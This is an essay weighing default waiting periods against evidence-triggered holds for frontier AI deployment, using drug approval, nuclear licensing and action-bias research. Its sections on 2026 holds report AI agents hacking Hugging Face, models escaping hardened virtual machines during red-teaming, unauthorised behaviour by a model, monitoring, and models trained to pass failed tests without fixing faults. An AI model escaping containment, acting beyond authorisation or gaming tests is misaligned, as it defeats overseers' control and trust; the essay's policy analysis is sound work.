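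expected harm = P(useless) × P(approve, if useless) × harm from approving a useless drug + P(works) × P(reject, if it works) × harm from rejecting a drug that works

In their full calculation, they also count the harm to patients during the trial and choose the trial's size. They based the harm from rejecting a good drug on American data on the death and disability each disease causes, and they assumed that approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without benefiting them.

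The FDA's usual standard was too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments. The best threshold for that disease was about 24 to 28 percent, roughly ten times as lenient as the standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was too lax.

A simplified example shows how much the best threshold depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Suppose a drug has a 50 percent chance of working, and the trial is large enough to catch 80 percent of working drugs under the usual standard. The best thresholds for a trial of that size are as follows.

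| Which error is worse? | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a working drug is 5 times as bad | 20% | 2% |
| The errors are equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| Approving a useless drug is 5 times as bad | About 2.5% | About 20% |
| Approving a useless drug is 100 times as bad | 0.1% | 60% |

The last row is a problem for anyone who uses this research to argue for releasing AI models by default. If wrongly releasing a model could do a hundred times as much harm as wrongly withholding one, the best policy would be to hold back most of the safe models too. Supporters of release by default have to argue that the ratio is much lower, and slow drug approvals do not settle whether it is.

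Nobody has data on AI comparable to the statistics on pancreatic cancer. Carpenter (2024) argues that a simple version of drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the harms are deeply uncertain and partly because it is hard to say what the regulated product is. A pill is the same in every pharmacy, but a developer can give a model new tools or further training after an agency has tested it.

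### Nuclear licensing

The United States requires a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average wait for a construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The regulator's caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by half, and opponents were contesting more applications. At the Beaver Valley plant, the first reactor took six years to get from a construction permit to an operating licence, while the second, which got its permit in 1974, took thirteen years.

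Reformers complain that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has issued these licences since 1975, counts the dangers of a reactor but not the dangers of going without one. In a 2025 executive order, Trump accused the commission of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. In his Senate testimony, *NRC Regulations Must Be Credible, Predictable, Timely, and Proportionate to Risk*, Adam Stein asked that regulators consider the consequences of delay, including continued dependence on more polluting alternatives. People killed by coal smoke belong in the same invisible graveyard as the heart patients, because nobody connects their deaths with a reactor that never opened.

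Other factors besides licensing held reactors back. Stein himself calls any single-cause explanation of nuclear delay incomplete. Longstreth and colleagues note that orders for new reactors had slowed even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that recession and cheap shale gas helped end a hoped-for revival in the 2000s. The industry's decline therefore does not show how much damage licensing did.

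Defenders of independent review reply that an industry the public distrusts may be unable to build anything. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, let a company build the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit even though its own safety advisers had too little information to conclude that it could operate safely. Some of the fuel later melted. No radiation escaped, but the accident inspired a book called *We Almost Lost Detroit*. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing but warn that careless reform could cost nuclear power its public support and its investors. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, raised a similar concern after the administration fired one of the NRC's commissioners.

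Public confidence is hard to measure, and reformers can fairly suspect that regulators will use it to justify any delay. But caution doesn't necessarily hold a technology back. If a serious accident would bring much harsher rules, a modest amount of review may let an industry grow faster over the long run.

### From approval to a 60-day wait

Neither history compares a short, fixed wait with immediate release. Peltzman's study comes closest, and its results do not favour the critics. In his successful period, which produced more than 40 new drugs a year, companies had to wait 60 to 180 days before they could sell a drug. The decline came after Congress replaced that system with open-ended approval and a requirement to prove that drugs worked. Because both changes came at once, his figures cannot show how much damage the new default did by itself, but they do show that innovation can be rapid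 even with a wait of a few months.

The argument also depends on an official who can prolong the delay, such as an FDA reviewer who fears blame and asks for another study. A fixed wait needs no such official because it expires on its own, so nobody has to take responsibility for ending it.

Critics have a better point about how quickly AI changes. Out of Control contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a typical AI model stays current. The drug figure overstates how long review takes, since most of those years go to research and trials, and the FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. Still, a wait of 60 to 90 days is between 13 and 30 percent of that model's life. If the rule held back public release, customers would always be two or three months behind. Each model's useful life would be no shorter, though, because its replacement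 would arrive late as well.

A short wait may grow longer, because Amodei's outline would let an agency extend it substantially. The decision would then rest again with an official who has more to fear from a visible disaster than from a hidden loss. Critics think the June executive order is a recent example of a light rule that became a heavy one. Just Security argues that the order's voluntary scheme created the structure for mandatory review. Within weeks of the order, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company shut both down because it could not enforce the ban. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result a disguised licensing system.

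However, the government already had its export powers and used them without any law requiring companies to wait. Londoño opposes drug-style approval but concedes that it would at least offer due process and some predictability. He wants Congress to set clear limits on what officials can do. A law that set the wait at 60 days and required a new vote in Congress for any extension would meet much of the objection.

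## The case for holding only on evidence of danger

Under an evidence-triggered hold, the developer decides before testing which results would block a model's deployment and which safeguards would then allow it. Harmless models aren't delayed, but a dangerous one stays on hold until the developer has fixed the problem, however long that takes.

A fixed wait delays careful and careless companies alike by 60 days. Holding only on evidence of danger gives companies a reason to make their models safer, because they can avoid or shorten the delay by building better safeguards. Amodei prefers pauses tied to safeguards over limits on research computing for much the same reason, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

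*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts that METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and that the first company tried one that September. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed campaigns for a pause in AI development but thought they lacked a coherent policy, and he considered good scaling policies a necessary first step. A scaling policy is meant to specify when a pause should start and what should end it, which a bare demand for a pause leaves open.

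Another early proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have applied the same idea to the whole industry. Whenever one developer found a sufficiently dangerous capability, every frontier developer would pause certain work until someone had analysed the capability and adequate precautions were in place.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a company gets from a test to a decision.

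1. **Threshold.** The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.
2. **Evaluation.** The company tests whether a model has reached either level. Developers typically run such tests during training, before deployment and afterwards.
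3. **Required safeguard.** OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.
4. **Decision.** A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

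OpenAI can immediately release a model that tests below High. Once a model reaches High, the burden of proof shifts, and OpenAI has to satisfy itself that its safeguards are good enough. Like Google DeepMind's framework, OpenAI's makes release the default below the threshold and waiting the default above it.

Above the threshold, a developer can explain its reasoning in a safety case. OpenAI treats full safety cases for training runs as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

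The same method can govern internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument that its models are safe enough into separate claims, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It describes a review before internal deployment, and it rates catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as more likely when the model is used inside the company than when customers use it. This higher internal risk supports METR's warning that a safety check just before public release comes too late.

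A company can also move its own thresholds. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels it had imagined mostly in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its August report, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. These changes may be improvements, since the people who wrote the old thresholds were guessing about models that did not yet exist. But a commitment made in advance does little to constrain a company that can revise it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

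The person who led Anthropic's latest rewrite of the policy acknowledges part of this problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but readers could easily believe that the company had bound itself to pause alone. According to the post, Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### OpenAI's holds in 2026

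In July OpenAI described an internal trial of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A hold that depended only on pre-deployment tests would have missed these failures.

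The August pauses had two triggers. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several holds of different lengths:

- Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume once it met new security controls.
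- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold beyond those two weeks, and used smaller runs to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended.

OpenAI wrote about resuming frontier training in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. By then it had built offline environments for training and testing, and had used its strongest models to attack them. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program). The delay was useful because OpenAI spent it looking for weaknesses.

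OpenAI announced its next hold on 28 September, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks afterwards.

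Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* generally welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying fault, and asked for evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests. Without such evidence, a company could end a hold by training the model to pass the tests without fixing the fault.

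### Anthropic's three delays

Amodei's November essay disclosed three delays, and some press coverage merged them. Johnson, for instance, reported that the six-week delay was to a model's public release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly reported that it was to pre-training, which comes much earlier.

The pre-training delay was mainly to give Anthropic time to protect model weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. No incident prompted the delay, so it was a precaution rather than a response to evidence of danger.

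The company paused general releases because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, fell short of the standard more capable models require. The pause is due to end when the classifiers improve. Of the three, this is the clearest example of the middle position, because the company identified a fault and tied the pause to fixing it.

Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This resembles a default-to-wait rule because staff could not use the model fully until the company had finished its checks.

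OpenAI and Anthropic made all of these decisions themselves.

| Hold | Trigger | Length | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal access to a long-task model | Failures during internal use | Open-ended | New tests and monitoring, then limited access |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
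| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | The same | More than two weeks | Evidence of alignment and working safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | About seven weeks until the next version | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic: pre-training | None; a precaution | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic: general release | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Open-ended | Better classifiers |
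| Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Unfinished testing and controls | Open-ended | More testing and stronger controls |

These cases show that companies sometimes stop without a default wait, even when stopping is expensive. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused costly delays to frontier research. But the cases are weaker evidence that a written threshold makes a company stop. Only OpenAI's response to Astra clearly followed from a written threshold, and the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a reason to act. Nobody can count the models that companies should have stopped but whose faults went unnoticed.

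A hold can also cover too little. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose during development, long before the final version that outsiders usually test. OpenAI's August training pauses could have prevented an attack like that, but its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra could not.

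### What current law adds

The main American and European rules require frameworks, reports, risk assessments or audits. None sets a fixed number of days between training a model and using it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company that promised to hold a model at a certain threshold and then released it anyway could face a penalty. But the law also lets the company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state cannot stop it from choosing a weaker threshold.

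New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own threshold, though perhaps months after the release.

The European Union comes closer to making developers wait, since signatories to its Code of Practice must find a model's risks acceptable before releasing it. But the code gives 20 business days for evaluation only as a guide to thorough testing, and a developer can schedule that testing before its planned release date. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

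The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies have since agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, as Amodei notes, but it sets no waiting period.

Some of the strictest promises may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the EU's AI Act, and uses its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that exceed legal requirements. A company might therefore be free to abandon a hold that it promised only in a voluntary document. Amodei's outline would give such holds legal force. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress empower a federal centre for AI standards to decide when a pause is warranted.

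### When the tests are inconclusive

The main weakness of holding only on evidence of danger is that an inconclusive test does not trigger a hold. For example, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards of GPT-5.5, which it released in 2026, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

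A rule that stopped models only when someone found a serious fault would have let GPT-5.5 through, but a default-to-wait rule requiring independent confirmation would have held it.

Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the test misses many dangerous models. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70 of them but also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. (The figures are only for illustration.) Then 885 models pass, of which 30 are dangerous:

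30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4 percent

A developer that stops only the models that fail the test would release all 885 that pass. A developer that had promised to keep each released model's chance of being dangerous below 1 percent would hold all 885 until it had a better test. If the better test wrongly flagged no more safe models than the current one, it would have to catch at least 92 of the 100 dangerous models.

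Supporters of evidence-triggered holds can therefore reply that a well-set threshold should depend on how much risk remains, so that missing evidence becomes a reason to stop. Companies already do this in some cases. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra because the model might be Critical.

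OpenAI's new monitoring procedure applies the same principle. Software watches a model during training and testing, and alerts staff if it appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity. They must therefore stop when they are uncertain, but only after an alert. The procedure still depends on the monitor detecting the problem, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning, which is part of what such monitors examine, does not always reflect its real goals.

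Treating uncertainty as a reason to stop also brings back the delays the middle position was meant to avoid. In the example above, the developer would hold 855 safe models to stop 30 dangerous ones. This may be worthwhile if one mistaken release could be catastrophic, but it makes the rule behave much like waiting by default. The two rules still differ for models clearly well below any dangerous capability, which an evidence-triggered rule would release on schedule.

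Someone still has to decide where "clearly below" ends. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

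## Is haste in AI deployment a bias or a response to competition?

A rule of waiting by default can correct action bias only in people who have it. Someone who acts quickly may be making a mistake, or may be responding sensibly to a rival or to the threat of blame. Researchers have struggled to tell the mistake from the sensible response even in football, where they can observe the same decision hundreds of times and count the results.

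### Why goalkeepers dive

The best-known evidence for action bias comes from a study of football penalties. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Penalties are taken from 11 metres, so the keeper usually has to move before seeing where the ball is going. Three judges watched recordings and marked where each kick went and whether the keeper dived or stayed in the middle. Keepers dived for 94 percent of the kicks. They saved 13 percent of the kicks they dived for (36 of 268) and 33 percent of those they stayed for (6 of 18).

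Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute this to regret. According to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, people feel worse about a bad result when it follows an unusual choice. Keepers usually dive, so one who dives the wrong way seems unlucky, but one who stands still while the ball goes into the corner looks as if they did not try.

The researchers also surveyed 32 top Israeli goalkeepers, and 25 of them considered diving more normal than staying. The evidence about regret was weaker. Seventeen keepers expected to feel equally bad about letting in a goal whether they dived or stayed. Of the other 15, 11 expected to feel worse after staying and four expected the opposite, a result that chance would produce about 6 percent of the time.

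The 33 percent figure probably overstates how well staying works. Ten of the 18 kicks that keepers stayed for went to the centre, although only 29 percent of all kicks did. Keepers saved six of those ten and none of the other eight. If they had faced the usual mix of kicks, staying would have saved about 17 percent (60 percent of 29 percent). That is still better than 13 percent, but the difference depends on very few kicks.

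A more serious problem is that kickers adapt. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that if keepers always stayed in the middle, kickers would aim for the sides and staying would stop working. They asked only what was best for a keeper given how kickers were then behaving, but their data also allow a rough estimate of what keepers should do when kickers respond.

| Share of kicks saved | Kick to a side | Kick to the centre |
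|---|---|---|
| **Keeper dives** | 16% (31 of 196) | 7% (5 of 72) |
| **Keeper stays** | 0% (0 of 8) | 60% (6 of 10) |

Suppose keepers stay for a share *s* of all kicks. The chance of a save is then:

kick to a side: 0.16 × (1 − *s*)

kick to the centre: 0.07 × (1 − *s*) + 0.60 × *s*

Kickers are equally likely to score by aiming at the centre or the sides when *s*, the share of kicks for which keepers stay in the centre, is about 0.13. If keepers stay less often, kickers do better aiming at the centre, and if they stay more often, at the sides. An unbiased keeper would therefore dive for about seven kicks in eight. Real keepers dived slightly more than this, but most of what looked like a bias is good play against kickers who adjust to what keepers do.

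Others have done this analysis with more data. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) added 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and concluded that keepers come close to their best strategy on average. Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, also concluded that diving is not a mistake and that frequent diving is not evidence of bias. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome for *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* as mixed, with the comment "statistically successful but flawed". *Penalty kicks as cross-fertilization*, a later review by two of the original authors, keeps the action-bias interpretation and also covers the game theory.

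Whether waiting helps also depends on a keeper's ability. Some keepers delay their dive to read the kicker's run-up, which gives them better information but less time to reach the ball. This is closer to a waiting rule than standing still is. In *Stop Guessing*, Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025) calculated from a large set of penalties that keepers should dive late 87 percent of the time, but they did so 38.5 percent of the time. The researchers think the gap probably arises because players differ in ability. Not every keeper can read a run-up and still reach the ball, and one who can't would gain little from waiting.

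### What tips people towards action or inaction

Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, surveyed people about choices in which they could help one of two sites. People preferred improving one site to preventing the other from deteriorating, even though the wording arbitrarily determined which site counted as improved. Some chose to make gains even when this meant imposing losses. Respondents had no rival to respond to, so the survey is better evidence than the penalty kicks are that people sometimes like to act for its own sake, although the choices were hypothetical.

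Patt and Zeckhauser accept that people often have good reasons to prefer action. In their account, the preference becomes a bias when people carry it into situations where those reasons don't apply.

In decisions about vaccination, by contrast, people tend to favor inaction. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe their earlier experiment, in which people imagined that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and people had to give the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000. Most people gave a much lower figure, and those who were reluctant to vaccinate averaged about 5. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of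 dying from flu.

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov, Baron and Sunstein (2012) report that people were much less reluctant to vaccinate when told that the children who would die from the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. People were more reluctant when told that some children were at special risk but that no test was available to identify them, even though the overall risk was the same. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that such research demonstrates an omission bias.

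Norm theory can explain both patterns, because what counts as normal depends on the role. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who had made the same disappointing profit, one after switching shares and the other after keeping them. Two-thirds thought the one who had kept them would feel better. Investors normally keep their shares, so they regret switching, while goalkeepers normally dive, so they regret standing still. The norm can also change within one job. Bar-Eli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people considered it more normal for a coach to change the team after a heavy defeat than to keep it the same.

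The blame people expect also affects whether they act or wait. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that a central bank may be tempted to "do something" in a bad economy so that it can at least say it tried. In a good economy, it may leave policy alone even when a change would help, because people would blame the change for any downturn. A drug regulator who expects an inquiry only over harmful approvals will likewise tend to delay. An AI executive may rush if the board is quicker to punish falling behind than taking a risk that turns out well.

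### Caesareans, lawsuits and surgical errors

In medicine, too, bias is hard to separate from other reasons for acting. *Evidencing general acceptability of open-label placebo use for tackling overtreatment* (Krockow, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) lists action bias among the causes of overtreatment, along with uncertain diagnoses and doctors' fear of lawsuits. Any of these could lead a doctor to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

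Caesarean sections have the same mix of causes. They rose from about 7 percent of births worldwide in 1990 to 21 percent in 2018. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation* (Elaraby, Altieri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 studies of how fear of lawsuits contributes to their use. Six described something like action bias, in which obstetricians operated to "do something" instead of waiting out an uncertain labour. Twenty-four reported the legal environment as a factor, and 19 reported pressure from patients and their families.

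In a survey of 403 Brazilian obstetricians, 67.5 percent believed that a vaginal birth carried the higher risk of a lawsuit if there were complications, while only 0.5 percent believed this of a caesarean. An obstetrician who holds that belief and operates without medical need may be acting rationally to protect themselves, even though the decision is bad for the patient.

The belief may also be wrong. Elaraby and colleagues cite evidence that medically unnecessary caesareans do not reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and suggest that doctors' fear may depend more on how they perceive the risk than on its size. Studies of the effect of lawsuits have had mixed results. In one American study, clinicians who had been sued were more likely to recommend a caesarean (17.2 percent against 11.3 percent), while another found only a modest effect. Many studies did not separate necessary operations from unnecessary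 ones, so they cannot show how often doctors acted when they should have waited.

Research on surgeons has a different weakness. Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, reviewed 21 studies and found both action bias and omission bias in the same three. One of these three linked both biases to more errors in managing patients.

But all three looked at cases with complications, and none of the 21 studies directly examined what caused a bias. When a patient does badly, a reviewer can easily conclude that the surgeon was too eager if they operated, or too slow if they waited. Studying AI companies only after something went wrong would have the same flaw.

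### What pushes AI companies to hurry

None of this research measured decisions to deploy AI, so it cannot show whether AI companies have an action bias. They do have other reasons to hurry. A leading company that waited alone could lose most of its short lead over American rivals, and while it waited it would not be able to use the new model to help build the next one. Rivalry with China adds to the pressure, because executives and officials who fear that it will build powerful AI first can see any American delay as a risk in itself.

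In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The letter, which has 1,386 signatories, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people who report the pressure also help decide how fast their companies go. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally.

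This statement is testimony, not a measurement. People are more comfortable thinking that rivals force them to hurry than that they are impatient, and people with a bias often do not notice it. The statement also concerns the pace of AI research more than product releases. Still, the request is some evidence of competitive pressure, because an employee who thought the bosses were merely impatient could ask them to slow down and would not need an international effort.

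Anthropic's conduct also fits the competitive explanation. Its own wait is much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone, which makes sense if it would accept a longer delay only when its rivals had to accept it too. But a company could also easily recommend a rule it did not expect to become law. Neither competition nor habit always prevents delay, since both OpenAI and Anthropic put models on hold in 2026 at considerable cost.

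Competition could also create a bias in the way Patt and Zeckhauser describe. A company that has succeeded by launching before its rivals learns to move fast. Its staff may then hurry decisions that could wait a week with little harm, such as when to let a new model work on the company's own security systems.

Experience might not correct the habit. In *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment* (2001), Patt and Zeckhauser argue that frequent feedback tends to drive out bad decisions, and that mistakes persist when people rarely face the same problem twice. A goalkeeper sees the result of a dive within a second. An AI company soon learns whether a launch has brought in customers, but it might launch 19 models without harm, and conclude that haste is safe, before the 20th causes a disaster.

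There are at least three possibilities. Haste may be bad for the company, which is action bias in the strict sense. It may be good for the company and bad for everyone else, like an unnecessary caesarean that protects the doctor. Or it may be good for both, if competition brings people useful models sooner at an acceptable risk. Evidence that companies are racing makes action bias less necessary as an explanation for haste, but it does not show whether the race is harmful.

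### Private defaults and shared rules

A company that suspects its own staff of action bias can do much to correct it alone. It could hold every new model for 30 days unless a senior committee voted to deploy sooner. Staff who would have deployed the model out of habit would then have to justify deploying it early. On balance, the company would lose nothing, because action bias means acting when waiting has the better expected result.

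Waiting by default does little about competition. Imagine two companies that each gain 10 if both wait and 6 if both deploy immediately. If only one deploys, it gains 12 and the other gains 3. Each company gains more by deploying immediately, whether its rival waits (12 instead of 10) or deploys (6 instead of 3). The committee would therefore vote to deploy sooner every time, and that would be the right decision for the company.

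If a law fined any company 4 for deploying early, a company whose rival waited would gain 8 by deploying and 10 by waiting. If the rival deployed, the company would gain 2 by deploying and 3 by waiting. Both companies would therefore wait and gain 10 each, instead of the 6 each would get without the law.

A legal waiting period would restrain AI companies whether their haste came from action bias or competition, so its supporters need to show only that the haste does more harm than good. The cause matters much more to anyone who hopes that companies will adopt long waits voluntarily. If competition explains most of the haste, companies will shorten or override those waits whenever a rival gets close.

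### How to tell the two apart

One test would compare how long a company takes to deploy when a rival is close behind with how long it takes when it has a comfortable lead. A company responding to competition should take more time when it is further ahead, while one acting out of habit should hurry in both cases. The comparison would be imperfect because companies do not know exactly how far ahead they are, and a hasty company may be ahead because of its haste.

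Before each deployment, company executives could also record what they expected to gain or lose by deploying now and by waiting a month. If they often deployed when their own estimates favoured waiting, that would be good evidence of bias, unless bonuses or promotions rewarded them for launching. If their estimates favoured deployment but they repeatedly overestimated what they would lose by waiting, they would be making the kind of mistake that obstetricians may make about lawsuits. The 2026 holds offer a few real delays to check such estimates against.

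Researchers could give the people who make deployment decisions a hypothetical model with fixed test results and randomly vary two details: whether a rival is about to launch, and whether the model is released or held if nobody decides. If participants were much more willing to wait when no rival was about to launch, competition would be the better explanation for haste. If they still hurried when waiting clearly had the better expected result, that would point to action bias. A strong effect from the default alone would suggest that a company could change its behaviour without being required to by law. A company might also randomise the default for minor releases, much as researchers have tested mandatory second opinions in hospitals, because evidence from real decisions would be more convincing.

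Krockow and colleagues' remedy for action bias suggests another way to test whether haste comes from bias or competition. They propose giving some patients a harmless placebo instead of an unnecessary antibiotic, so that doctor and patient feel they have done something. An AI company could similarly give impatient staff useful work on a delayed model, such as testing it or showing it to a few trusted users. This might satisfy an urge to act, but it would not replace sales lost to a competitor. If staff then stopped pressing for an early launch, impatience was probably part of the reason for their haste.

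The most direct evidence would come from how companies reacted to a law that made them all wait. If competition were the main cause of haste, companies should mostly accept the delay once their rivals faced it too. Requests for exemptions would be harder to interpret, because a company might still fear foreign rivals or want its revenue sooner.

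## Do defaults and second opinions change decisions?

Some of the haste at AI companies may be action bias. Waiting by default would correct it only if defaults change what experienced people decide, and a required second opinion would help only if those people listen to it. Researchers have not tested either at AI companies, but they have tested both on doctors, who are also trained, confident and used to acting.

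### How strong defaults are

Organ donation is the standard example of a default changing decisions. In countries that register people as donors unless they object, well over 90 percent are typically on the register, while far fewer join in countries where people have to sign up. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, each comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely. The default raised uptake in 46 cases, had no significant effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two.

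Defaults can work because keeping them takes no effort, because people read them as a recommendation, or because people see them as something they already have and don't want to give up. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when a default worked as a recommendation or as the status quo. A 30-day hold should therefore have a larger effect in a company whose staff believe leadership wants them to wait than in one whose staff see the hold as paperwork.

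Published averages may be too high, because journals prefer striking results. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. Another team used a different correction and got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

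Those averages mix defaults with weaker nudges such as reminders and labels, and the research blog Data Colada has criticised averaging such different things at all. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, Maier and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.12 after correcting for publication bias, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They considered this evidence inconclusive. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection of studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

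Effects also tend to be smaller outside research journals. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared published trials with 126 trials that two American government nudge units ran on 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials. They attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication. The government units mostly tested letters and reminders rather than defaults, so their results give more reason to distrust large published effects than to dismiss defaults.

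In experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021), defaults had more influence on people who had to choose quickly, and little or none on those who had longer. AI companies usually spend weeks preparing a release, and senior people discuss it at length. If these results apply to such companies, a default would restrain them more in small, quick decisions, such as giving another team access to a new model, than in the launch of a flagship model.

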